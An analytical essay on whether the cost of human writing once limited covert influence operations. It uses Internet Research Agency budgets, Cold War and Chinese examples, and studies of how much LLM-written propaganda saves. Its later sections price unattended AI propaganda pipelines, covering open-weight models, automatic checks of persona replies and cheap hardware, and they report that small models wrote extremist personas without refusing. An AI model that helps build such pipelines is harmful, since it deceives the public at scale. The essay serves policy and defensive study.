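# Does cost protect the public from mass persuasion? Influence operations before and after AI-written text

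## The claim that cost limits mass persuasion

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change the beliefs or behaviour of a target audience. Governments, political parties and hired firms run these operations, often on social media, using invented people, sham news sites and networks of accounts that praise one another. Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed online as Black Americans and as conservative American activists. Until recently, people had to write all of this material. Large language models, AI systems trained on text that can write and converse, can now do so at very low cost. Some researchers and AI companies fear that the expense of human writing was protecting the public.

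The definition follows *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a joint work of the AI company OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and a research centre at Georgetown University. It does not depend on whether the message is true or who sends it. A true story told by a hundred fictitious locals therefore counts as an influence operation, but a false rumour that someone passes on in good faith does not. Ordinary campaigning and advertising also aim to change minds, sometimes with dubious claims, but the party or company puts its name to the message, so the audience can discount it accordingly. Some cases are harder to classify. A candidate who knowingly lies under their own name is deceptive without being covert, and some of the firms that run covert campaigns for hire look like normal marketing agencies.

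Not all operations try to persuade. Some aim to stir up people who already agree, and others try to distract by filling a conversation with irrelevant or contradictory material until an awkward story gets lost. Goldstein and colleagues point out that the quality of each post matters far less to an operator who only wants to distract.

### What an operation pays for

Friction is anything that makes an action slower, harder or more expensive without forbidding it. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a scale that runs from what happens by default, through what is legal but annoying, to what is physically impossible. People do much more of an activity when it moves one step towards the easy end. Mowshowitz thinks less friction is better in most of life, but that some of it is "load bearing", meaning that a system depends on it. For example, anyone may email a stranger,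 but this works only while few people exploit it at scale. The worry about influence operations is that the labour of writing was this kind of friction and protected the public from mass persuasion.

The same labour also kept out people with honest purposes. Machine translation will help immigrants read a ballot paper as well as helping foreign propagandists write fluent Portuguese. Gao, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, counts language barriers among the frictions that shut citizens out of politics, and notes that the European Union and the Canadian government use machine translation to lower them.

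An influence operation has production costs and delivery costs. Production costs cover writing or making the messages, including the skill and research required. Delivery costs cover the accounts, advertising and recruitment needed to put messages before people and get their attention. Delivery succeeds when it produces an exposure, meaning that a person sees a message or takes part in a conversation. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) modelled only production costs and warned that, for some operations, production may cost less than maintaining fake accounts or finding suitable channels. Some operations need hardly any writing. In a campaign that Twitter removed in 2021, supporters of the Tanzanian government targeted activists' accounts by filing false copyright complaints.

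### Where the argument comes from

The general argument predates AI models that could write well. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued that AI could take over tasks in an attack that ordinarily require human labour, intelligence and expertise, and that cheaper attacks would mean more attackers, more frequent attacks and more targets. They applied this argument to hacking and drones as well as targeted propaganda.

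A year later OpenAI acted on this reasoning. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could continue a prompt in coherent English for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that such technologies were "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". The company released a version with 117 million parameters immediately and one with 345 million in May, but withheld the full model until November. It used this approach, which it called staged release, to give outsiders time to study each size before the next one appeared.

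GPT-2 was weak by present standards. It produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. But OpenAI had also adapted it to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating, which suggested how a less scrupulous user might steer it. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledged that motivated actors could build an equivalent without its help.

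Goldstein and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, made the argument most fully. They drew on an October 2021 workshop of thirty specialists and sorted the likely changes into actors, behaviour and content, three categories that disinformation researchers already used.

They write that "one limitation on actors who run disinformation campaigns is cost." If language models remove some of that cost, poorer and less skilled actors can run campaigns too. Their example is a Harvard medical student who in 2019 submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Volunteers could not tell these comments from comments written by people.

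Some of the changes in behaviour are familiar tactics used at greater volume, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others. Models also allow personalisation, which means adapting a message to what is known about its recipient. A website could show a different article to every combination of age, region and politics, or a chatbot could argue with each target separately. Hiring enough writers to do either would cost too much.

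AI would improve the content produced by propagandists who know little of their audience's language or culture. It would also let them stop pasting the same sentences across hundreds of accounts, a habit that often exposes operations. Inside Syria Media Center, a news site that was a front for Russian military intelligence, was exposed because its invented journalists began plagiarising each other and an editor elsewhere noticed.

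Goldstein and colleagues present all this as a set of possibilities, though they are highly confident that propagandists will find models useful.

### The five premises

Taken together, these works supply the parts of an argument that none of them sets out in full:

1. Effort, skill and knowledge of the audience used to limit influence operations.
2. AI removes those costs.
3. Those costs, rather than the cost of delivery, were what held operations back.
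4. More persuasion, or better persuasion, by such actors means more harm.
5. Restricting the tools can restore the cost at an acceptable price.

The premises can fail separately. Goldstein and colleagues defend the historical claim, arguing that limited resources, poor messages and easy detection have all held operations back. Their account of resources includes both how many writers an actor can hire, which is a production cost, and how many accounts it can obtain, which is a delivery cost. Resources could have limited past campaigns, and AI could make writing nearly free, but if the scarce resource was accounts, cheap text would leave operations roughly as limited as before.

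Such doubts appeared early. Musser cites commentators who thought disinformation was already so cheap to write that automating it would save little. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on an internet forum, proposes that the scarce resource is instead the time people spend in personal conversation. Short messages seem to change political opinions very little, whereas friends and partners probably change them a good deal, and no campaign can assign a friend to every voter. If that is right, cheap posts are a minor problem even in large numbers, but a popular AI companion that expresses opinions could be a serious one.

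AI may also remove less of the cost than it appears to, because persuading a particular town requires knowing what worries its residents as well as writing fluently. Persuasion and harm also don't always go together. Rival operations may cancel each other out, and a clumsy operation that persuades nobody can still do damage, because people who learn that fakes are circulating may begin to distrust genuine sources too.

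The last premise concerns remedies. An access restriction is a limit, set by a model's developer or by law, on who may use the model or what it may be used for. Developers can enforce one most easily on a hosted model, because they run it themselves and can monitor its use and close accounts. They can't do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Someone could therefore accept the other premises and still think access restrictions useless. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that another organisation could train its own copy for about $100,000. Withholding the model would keep it from small groups for a while, but would do little to keep it from a foreign government. Howard still thought the delay had some value, and did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released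 the model.

### Receiving and accepting

Whether production or delivery limits mass persuasion depends on how persuasion works. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In his account, people who follow politics closely receive many messages but reject more of those that clash with their existing views, while inattentive people are easier to persuade but harder to reach. Better writing helps persuade people to accept a message, but only if they receive it.

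Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, object that almost all research on models and political persuasion measures acceptance alone. The participants in an experiment have agreed to read the text or talk to the chatbot, so the experimenter skips the step on which real campaigns spend much of their money. What such an experiment yields is the persuasive effect, the average change in attitude among people exposed, compared with similar people who were not, usually in percentage points. To get from there to a price, one needs the cost of exposure as well:

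cost per persuaded person = cost of one exposure ÷ persuasive effect of one exposure

Chen and colleagues work this out for online video advertisements in an American election. A thousand showings cost about $50, or five cents each. They put the lasting effect of one showing at 0.05 percentage points, which is five people in ten thousand, and $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 comes to $100. (The "persuaded person" is a statistical one, the net gain of a single supporter across everybody who saw the advertisement.)

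The $100 figure is only as reliable as the estimate of the video's effect. In the experiment, people who had to watch a persuasive video were still about 5 points more favourable to its cause some weeks later. Real viewers are less attentive, so Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect would survive outside a survey, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would lower the cost to about $7. The choice between these guesses about attention changes the result by a factor of fourteen, even if the script costs the same.

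The cost of an exposure also includes a share of the production cost, including the script. An operation pays for production once per message, so the production cost per viewer shrinks as the audience grows. If an advertisement costs $5,000 to make and a million people see it, production adds half a cent per viewer to the five cents of delivery. When someone types individual replies to strangers, and only three or four people read each one, the typing may account for most of the cost of each exposure.

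### What free writing can buy

It follows that there is a ceiling on what free writing can do for a given operation, and the ceiling depends on a single number. Let each message cost *w* to write and *d* to deliver, and let *s* be the share of the budget that goes on writing, so that *s* = *w*/(*w* + *d*). A fixed budget *B* buys *B*/(*w* + *d*) messages. Once writing is free, it buys *B*/*d*. Dividing the second figure by the first gives (*w* + *d*)/*d*, which equals

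1/(1 − *s*)

If writing takes 10% of an operation's budget, making it free multiplies what the budget buys by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If writing takes 80%, the multiple is 1/0.2, or 5. For a tenfold gain, writing would have to take 90% of the budget. If AI only halves the cost of writing, the multiples for the 10% and 80% cases drop to about 1.05 and 1.7. The same relation is known in computing as Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a program is limited by that part's share of the running time.

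The payrolls and budgets of real operations are evidence of what *s* was in practice, but they may show a small *s* because operators who found writing expensive will have chosen tactics that needed little of it. Old budgets don't include the cost of holding a million separate conversations. Writing would have been nearly the entire cost of that kind of tactic, so the ceiling for it is high.

The calculation also assumes a fixed budget and considers one operation at a time. It does not estimate how many new actors might start operations once the entry price falls, the change that Brundage and colleagues put first. It further assumes that the thousandth account costs no more than the tenth. If platforms catch more accounts as volume rises, or readers tire of the material, *d* goes up and the gain shrinks.

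Finally, it assumes the free text is as persuasive as the text it replaces. If the free text is *m* times as persuasive, the multiple becomes *m*/(1 − *s*), and the operation breaks even when *m* equals 1 − *s*. An operation that spent 10% of its budget on writing is worse off after switching if the new text is more than 10% less persuasive. One that spent 80% would break even with text a fifth as persuasive.

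## What influence operations cost when people wrote everything

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid hundreds of people to post online under invented names, first for Russian readers and later for American ones. Its costs are better documented than those of most operations because hackers leaked its emails, former employees talked to reporters, and American prosecutors obtained its financial records.

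The company chose human writers rather than robots. In 2013, one of its managers told a reporter posing as a job applicant that robots could increase visits to a website but "work mechanically", and that the Russian search engine Yandex sometimes banned them. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recounts the interview and gives the early quota as about 100 posts a day.

Global Voices (2015) reported that the agency employed more than 400 people by 2015. One of them, Lyudmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments per shift, according to Spyscape's *Inside Russia’s Notorious ‘Internet Research Agency’ Troll Farm*. Shifts lasted 12 hours, so she had about four minutes for each message. She earned 41,000 rubles ($778) a month. Alan Baskayev, who worked nights, earned 50,000 rubles ($860), which was well above the city's average according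 to The Moscow Times' *Former Russian Troll Describes Night Shift as 'Bacchanalia'* (2017).

Musser estimates from job advertisements and press reports that Russian operations paid workers $1.41 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. Output ranged from about five tweets an hour for staff who managed Twitter accounts to 25 comments an hour at Cyber Front Z, a later operation. Dividing pay by output gives 6 cents to $1.91 per message, the range Musser's cost model uses.

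### Passing as American

Writing for Americans required training, research and travel. In 2014 the Internet Research Agency began training staff to post in the comment sections of sites such as Fox News and the Huffington Post, according to leaked plans described in BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia’s Troll Army Hit America*. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, a 2018 indictment, describes a department focused on the United States that had more than eighty staff by July 2016. Its analysts tracked the size and activity of American political groups online. In June 2014 two employees spent three weeks gathering intelligence in nine states, having claimed on their visa applications that the trip was personal. Two colleagues who applied with them did not get visas.

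Maintaining the false identities took constant work. Staff worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and consulted lists of American holidays. Reviewers checked whether posts looked authentic and told the writers how to improve them. The IT department rented servers inside the United States to hide where the traffic came from, and employees opened PayPal accounts with the social security numbers of real Americans. A former employee told the Russian business outlet RBC, in an interview that The Moscow Times summarised, that whenever Facebook blocked a user, the IT department bought new proxy servers and the work began again.

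The case against the agency never came to trial, but the reporting and the leaked records broadly agree with the indictment on its size.

### Where the money went

Meduza (2018) cites records of about 500 employees and a budget of about $1 million a month. *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's affidavit against the chief accountant, reports actual spending of about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. These sums covered a group of companies that also targeted audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union.

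The American unit had 90 staff at its peak and spent $2.3 million between June 2015 and August 2017, according to RBC figures reported by Talking Points Memo. It spent about $85,000 a month, or a twelfth of what the whole group was spending. Nextgov's *Russia’s Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017) lists about $120,000 for promotion on social media and $80,000 for American activists, who did not suspect where the money came from.

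Those two items are delivery costs, and together they make up less than 9% of the total. Salaries probably account for most of the rest, since ninety people on Baskayev's pay for 27 months would cost $2.1 million. If the remaining 91% had all gone on writing, the formula 1/(1 − *s*) implies that free text would have let the unit do about eleven times as much for the same money. But the same employees also opened accounts, replaced banned ones, ran groups and courted activists. If that work took half their time, writing's share, *s*, falls to 46% and the multiple to 1.8. The published figures do not separate writing from this other work, so it is unclear whether writing was the main expense, even for the best-documented operation of its kind.

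The American department reached people cheaply. In September 2016 it posted more than 1,000 pieces of content a week and reached between 20 and 30 million people over the month, according to Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked “Troll Factory”* (2017). At the unit's average rate of spending, each piece cost about $20, or less if the count leaves out tweets and comments. The cost per person reached was 0.3 to 0.4 cents, including salaries, compared with five cents per showing of the online video advertisement that Chen and colleagues priced. However, "reached" probably includes people who scrolled past without reading.

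### An election campaign in 1964

During the Cold War a foreign government had to pay far more for a large audience. In 1975 a US Senate committee published the costs of a CIA effort to keep the socialist Salvador Allende from winning Chile's 1964 presidential election. The CIA prepared in 1961 by building relationships with political parties and setting up propaganda outlets, then spent nearly $4 million on some fifteen projects. About $2.6 million of that supported the campaign of the winner, the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei. Frei did not know where the money came from.

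By June 1964 a propaganda group funded by the CIA was producing twenty radio spots a day for stations in Santiago and the provinces. It also made news broadcasts and cartoons, and soon it was distributing 3,000 posters a day. This took three years of preparation and people who could write, draw and perform for Chilean voters.

Four million dollars in 1964 was worth about $31 million in 2016 prices, and some 2.5 million people voted in that election. The Russian unit spent less than a tenth as much on a country of more than 300 million. The comparison is rough because the CIA also paid for party organisation and Russian wages were low. Still, people wrote the material in both cases, so cheaper writing cannot explain most of the difference. Well before language models could write, social media had made it far cheaper to reach an audience.

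### Civil servants as commenters

The Chinese government produced far more messages than the Russian agency, apparently without hiring anyone to do so. The state was rumoured to pay people half a yuan, about $0.08, for each supportive comment they posted. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) tested this rumour against leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. Government offices had supplied 99.3% of the 43,757 posts in the emails. The posts did not look automated, and nothing suggested that the people who wrote them received extra pay.

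About 80% of these posts praised China, its martyrs or its revolutionary history. Almost none argued with critics. Within hours of a riot in Xinjiang, the district reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from events that might lead to protest. Such work depends more on coordination than on skill.

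They estimate the national total at 448 million posts a year. They scaled up one year of leaked posts to cover accounts in Zhanggong district that the emails did not mention, then used numbers of internet users to extend the result to the province and the country. This assumes that the district is typical. The calculation also uses two different counts of the province's internet users, which raises the rate from 0.53 posts per user in the district to 0.73 at the provincial step. Applying 0.53 to the whole country gives about 328 million posts.

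Either figure is enormous but affordable. If the rumour had been true, 448 million posts would have cost about $36 million a year. In practice, people already on the government's payroll wrote the posts during their working hours.

### Did the cost of writing hold operations back?

Russian operators made many mistakes that more money or skill might have prevented. Musser notes that writers who had to fill a quota saved time by copying text between accounts, at the risk of exposure. In a 2015 article that StopFake republished, the journalist Adrian Chen describes hoax videos whose narrator tried to sound American but sounded "vaguely Australian".

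The agency's staff also had a patchy knowledge of their audience. The agency had been studying American politics for two years when, in mid-2016, a Texan activist told its staff to concentrate on "purple states", which either party could win. After that they used the phrase constantly. Internal guidance from 2017, which Holt quotes, includes sensible advice against sharing headlines from the right-wing site Breitbart in liberal groups, but also crude generalisations about which minorities can follow complicated sentences.

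These failings support the first premise, that cost used to limit operations. But the agency still fooled people. One employee wrote to a relative that "the Americans believed that it was written by their people".

These costs did not keep the number of messages down either. Several governments could fill a platform with messages before AI could write them. BuzzFeed News' *New Data Reveals How Some Of Russia's Online Trolls Went Viral* analysed 3.26 million tweets from the Russian accounts. Archives that Twitter released in 2020 hold about 43 million tweets from a network promoting Serbia's governing party and about 37 million from a network linked to Turkey's governing party. Many of these were retweets, which take no writing.

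Most of this volume achieved little. A Russian tweet needed only 79 retweets to rank in the top 1%. In contrast, a page opposing immigration reached almost 1.4 million people in one week of July 2017. A little over 400 of its Facebook posts, spread over about nine months, were written under the name of one invented woman, "Bertha Malone". The agency got more out of a page with a loyal audience than out of thousands of tweets that nobody retweeted. Perhaps its best writers were scarce, in which case skill did limit it, or perhaps a few accounts gained a following early and kept growing. The figures fit both explanations, and in either case more text of average quality would not have helped much.

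A lack of money for writers does not seem to have limited the group either. Its monthly budget request rose from about $1 million for February 2017 to over $1.9 million for June 2018, even though Facebook had publicly exposed its advertising in between. In the first half of 2018 it spent about $66,000 on Facebook and Instagram advertising, out of a proposed budget of more than $10 million. Its backer, the catering magnate Yevgeny Prigozhin, could evidently have paid for more writing or more advertising.

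### Whether anyone changed their mind

Message counts and budgets don't show whether people were persuaded. Two research teams tried to measure this by linking people's survey answers to their Twitter accounts.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 1,496 Americans. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in April 2016 and just before the November election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and picked out those from accounts Twitter later identified as Russian. They could tell that a post had been available in someone's timeline, but not whether the person had read it.

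In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of about 4 Russian posts a day in their timelines, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average is misleading because 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the typical respondent had none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. Among the Russian accounts, 1% supplied 89% of the posts that respondents had in their timelines.

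Eady and colleagues then compared changes in each person's views with the number of Russian posts in that person's timeline. They found no meaningful relationship between the number of posts and people's positions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. They estimated that the posts lowered the vote for Donald Trump, the candidate the agency favoured, by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

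In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October and November 2017. Among people who interacted with a Russian account between the surveys, for instance by liking or following it, they found no significant change in any of six outcomes. Four outcomes came from the survey, two measuring hostility to the other party and two measuring ideology. The other two were how many political accounts a person followed and how one-sided that selection was.

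That result compares only 44 people who had interacted with the accounts with 1,106 who had not. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.3 standard deviations. By comparison, Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted issue advertisements moved opinion by about 0.01 standard deviations. Bail and colleagues also ran a longer comparison, from February 2016 to April 2018, in which 213 people had interacted with the accounts. They again detected no effect, but the only outcome available was ideology on a five-point scale.

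Neither team could ethically assign Russian posts at random, so other differences between people who encountered the posts and people who did not may hide an effect or create the appearance of one. Both studies cover only Twitter, and Facebook had several times as many American users. They also do not measure the effects of hacking political opponents' emails, or of the mistrust that spread once Americans learned of the campaign. Eady and colleagues suggest that the operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

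The studies make a large direct effect on Twitter users unlikely, but they cannot exclude a small one, which might matter in a close election. The upper end of the interval in Eady and colleagues' study is 0.78 points, almost exactly Trump's margin in Wisconsin. That was his narrowest win according to the paper, though Hillary Clinton would have needed other states as well.

Even an effect far too small for either study to detect could have been good value for the agency. Suppose each person it reached in September 2016 became 0.01 percentage points more likely to support its side. At a third of a cent per person reached, the agency would have spent about $33 per person persuaded, a third of the figure for the video advertisement. But reaching 25 million people would have gained it only 2,500 supporters.

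Most people saw no Russian posts in a typical week, and those who saw the most already supported the candidate the posts favoured. This suggests that the posts persuaded few Americans because they reached few undecided voters. Someone who accepts the first premise could instead read these results as proof that the protection worked, because human writers were too few and too clumsy to persuade many people. But more fluent writing would not by itself have put the posts in front of undecided voters.

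The cost of writing probably mattered most to groups that it kept from starting an operation. The American unit needed about $85,000 a month and dozens of people who could pass as American in writing, which is beyond most small political groups and lone fanatics. How many it deterred is unknown, since investigators can only count operations that existed. A government, or a businessman with government contracts, could easily find the same sum. Cost may therefore have limited who could run such an operation, but not how much harm a rich state could do with one.

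## How much automated writing saves

Ten million social media posts would cost about $4.4 million to write by hand at the wages Russian operations have paid. If a language model drafts them and a person checks every draft, the cost falls to about $1.3 million. Both figures follow from Musser's calculation, which covers only production costs.

### The price of a post

A post written by hand costs the writer's hourly wage, *w*, divided by the number of posts written in an hour, *L*. Musser had only rough ranges for both, so the calculation averages 10,000 random combinations, which gives $0.44 a post. (Dividing the middle wage by the middle output gives only 36 cents. The average is higher because the slowest writers are so expensive.)

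When a model does the drafting, a person still writes the prompts and reads the results, then approves, touches up or discards each one. Suppose a person can do this α times as fast as writing. Each draft then costs *w*/(α*L*) in labour, plus a computing cost, *c*. If only a share *p* of the drafts are usable, the operator pays for 1/*p* drafts to get one post:

cost per reviewed post = (*w*/(α*L*) + *c*) ÷ *p*

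If a post costs $0.44 to write by hand, and a reviewer can check AI drafts five times as fast as a writer can write posts, the labour on each draft costs 8.8 cents. Computing adds about a cent, bringing the total to 9.8 cents. If three drafts in four are usable, a finished post costs 9.8 ÷ 0.75, or about 13 cents. The operator saves 31 cents a post, or 70%, and about $3.1 million over ten million posts.

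Because computing is such a small part of the cost, a model saves money roughly when α > 1/*p*, meaning that the speed-up must exceed the number of drafts needed for each usable post. If a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, the model saves money as long as the reviewer rejects fewer than four drafts in five.

Across all the combinations Musser tried, the average break-even point was 25% usable drafts, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Once half the drafts are usable, the model is cheaper in almost every case, according to CSET's *How much money could large language models save propagandists*, Musser's summary for policymakers. At 75% usable, the average saving over ten million posts was $3 million, but the interval is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mostly because wages and output are uncertain.

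The break-even point depends almost entirely on α, which nobody had measured for propagandists. Musser instead took a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who accept or reject code suggested by AI. The evidence on *p* was slightly better. When researchers had GPT-3, a 2020 model, write 18 propaganda articles, only two missed the intended claim. That 89% success rate is far above 25%, though making the intended claim is a low bar for "usable".

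States had little reason to train their own model. Musser compared a free model, adapted for $600 and usable 85% of the time, with one that costs $4.6 million to train and is usable every time. The better model saves only about a cent a post, because it spares the reviewer just one bad draft in seven. An operator would need about 410 million posts to recover the training cost. The Chinese government may write that many in a year, if King and colleagues' estimate is right, but the work is split among many offices, and no single office would recover the cost. The operator could also lose money if someone released a better free model in the meantime, as has happened since 2023.

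### Where the assumptions matter

Musser assumes that wages are constant and that reviewers earn the same as writers. But a reviewer who can tell whether people in Ohio would find a joke funny may be harder to hire than a writer who fills a quota of comments. If reviewers earn twice as much as writers, the post in the example costs 25 cents instead of 13, and the saving shrinks from 70% to 44%. If an operator pays American salaries to both, it saves more dollars on each post, but the percentage saved barely changes because the costs of writing and reviewing rise together.

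The calculation is also for short posts of about 40 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Musser warns that a model might be reliable enough for tweets but not for news articles, so each task needs its own estimate of *p*.

Ten million is a lot of original posts for an influence operation to write. Musser counts three countries whose networks appear to have exceeded that number in the archives Twitter released between 2018 and 2021: Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. But many of the Serbian and Turkish tweets were retweets, and much of the Saudi and Egyptian output was automated verses from the Quran. Nobody was paid to write those posts, so automated writing would have saved no wages on them.

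The largest omission, as Musser acknowledges, is the cost of accounts, which can easily exceed the cost of writing. Around Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks, or about five each. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, uses this network as a yardstick for the size of an AI campaign. At 44 cents a tweet, human writers would have cost $2.20 per account. If opening and running each account cost more than that, the accounts would have cost more than the text.

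### What a draft costs in 2026

Musser's figure of about a cent per draft for computing is now far too high. In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for text from GPT-4, then its best model. In September 2026 it charged $0.50 per million for text from GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, and $0.10 per million for prompt tokens. At those prices, a 40-token post with a 500-token prompt costs $0.00007, and ten million drafts cost about $700.

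Prices can rise as well as fall. At the end of July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model by about 80%, under pressure from cheaper Chinese models (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Two weeks later the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its V4-Flash model's peak-hour price for generated text from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens (Rai, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, 2026). An operator producing ten million posts would pay about $400 more as a result.

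The best models have not become cheap in the same way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, though with a lot of scatter, while the price of the most expensive class followed hardly any trend. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of completing whole tests in science, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, but the cost of running the newest models rose at least threefold a year, because they are larger and produce more text while reasoning.

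OpenAI notes on its rate card that higher reasoning effort can raise the total cost of a request even though the price per token stays the same. If GPT-6 Astra, which costs $50 per million tokens, produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each tweet, the tweet would cost nearly six cents, but few tweets need the best model available.

Using the cheapest current model lowers the cost of the reviewed post in the example from 13 cents to just under 12. Better drafts would save somewhat more. If every draft were usable, a post would cost 8.8 cents, almost all of it the reviewer's wage. The saving would then be 1 − 1/α, or 80% for a reviewer five times as fast as a writer. Neither cheaper computing nor a more capable model could raise it further, so an operator who wanted to save more would have to leave some drafts unread.

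### Taking away the reviewer

Reviewers used to be worth paying for. In experiments with GPT-3, propaganda the model wrote without human help was nearly as persuasive as real propaganda, and it became just as persuasive or more so once people edited the prompts and picked the best articles, according to a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Reviewers also catch embarrassing mistakes. In April 2023 a network of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, so its operators had evidently stopped checking. An operator who only wants to bury an awkward story under other material can tolerate such mistakes, and in 2023 Musser thought full automation was already workable for that purpose.

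Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models could stay in character without supervision. Three of the four models were open-weight, with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and the fourth was Gemini Nano, built into Google's Chrome browser. All ran on ordinary hardware. Olejnik gave each model eight invented personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic commenter on the far right, and had it reply to 180 threads from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The model answered the original post in one round and argued with the comment that had changed the poster's mind in the other.

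The four models wrote 11,520 replies, none of which was a refusal. One of the models, Qwen3-30B, graded all the replies for style, tone and political stance, and average scores were about 4 out of 5 for every model. The far-left and far-right personas became more extreme when they had someone to argue with. The grader marked 42% to 64% of their replies as extreme in the first round and 69% to 85% in the second, depending on the model.

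The study did not measure whether these replies would persuade anyone. Olejnik posted none of them, and no person read them for the study. Qwen3-30B graded its own replies along with the other models', although it gave its own the lowest marks for staying in character. The models also often missed the length Olejnik asked for, about 300 characters. The share of replies within 20% of that length ranged from 3% to 59%, depending on the model and the round.

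If a human reviews the drafts, getting the length wrong could wipe out the saving. In the first round, the share of usable drafts fell below Musser's 25% break-even point for all four models if the operator insisted on the right length. Without a reviewer, this hardly matters, because a computer can count characters and request another draft. Even a model that gets the length right only 3% of the time needs about 33 attempts, which together cost a quarter of a cent at GPT-6 Luna's price.

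Checking for tone and stance costs more than counting characters. Olejnik's grader made ten judgements of each reply. If each judgement uses 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, all ten cost about a tenth of a cent. The table below uses that figure for the unattended case and otherwise follows the worked example, with three in four drafts usable. The total of 65,000 posts matches the size of the Brexit network.

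| Method | Cost per post | 65,000 posts | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write everything | $0.44 | $28,600 | $4.4 million |
| A person reviews each draft, 2023 computing cost | $0.13 | $8,500 | $1.3 million |
| A person reviews each draft, 2026 price | $0.12 | $7,600 | $1.2 million |
| No reviewer, ten automatic checks | $0.0014 | $93 | $14,000 |

The last two rows give prices for a hosted model. An operator who fears losing access can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Puri estimated the computing needed for a campaign the size of the Brexit network and found that a single older data-centre chip, or a powerful Apple desktop, could probably handle it. Ten of these chips, enough for every kind of attack in the study, would cost "mere thousands of dollars" second-hand. Puri had to assume that models of up to 30 billion parameters write well enough for the job.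 Olejnik's results support that assumption for short replies in English.

The last row also leaves out the cost of building the system. An unattended operation needs a memory, so that a persona does not change its home town between conversations. It also needs rules for choosing which posts to answer, connections to each platform, and a way to disguise where its traffic comes from. Olejnik considers this integration work the remaining constraint, and in 2025 described human approval of each message as current practice and full autonomy as a medium-term prospect. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted propaganda, points out that AI agents can now write much of the software, so the work is getting cheaper.

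### A state, a contractor and a lone actor

These savings are modest for a state. The Internet Research Agency and its sister companies were spending about $12 million a year, so saving $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts would have been helpful but not decisive. If having staff review AI-written drafts had cut the writing costs of the agency's American unit by 70%, the unit could have done between 1.5 and 2.8 times as much for the same money, depending on how much of its staff's time went on writing. That is a real gain, but the unit's backer could have achieved the same increase by spending more.

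Some governments might not save anything. Chinese civil servants who write posts during office hours cost the same whether or not a model helps them. Musser adds that a department whose standing depends on the size of its staff may prefer to keep its writers, and that few people can complain about waste because propaganda's effects are so hard to measure. Russia made little use of faked video for years after the technology appeared, which suggests that propagandists do not always adopt a tool just because it exists.

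A commercial contractor has a stronger incentive to automate, because it keeps whatever it doesn't spend on wages. Musser cites public contracts in which governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations. A firm that charges 50 cents a post makes 6 cents when people write the post, 38 cents when people review a machine's draft, and nearly 50 cents when no one reviews it. Competition would probably lower prices over time and bring in customers who could not afford a troll farm, such as a local party or a company in a planning dispute. *Puppets or partners?* describes a service that firms could sell openly, in which real volunteers post messages that a central system writes. The firm would also save the cost of fake accounts.

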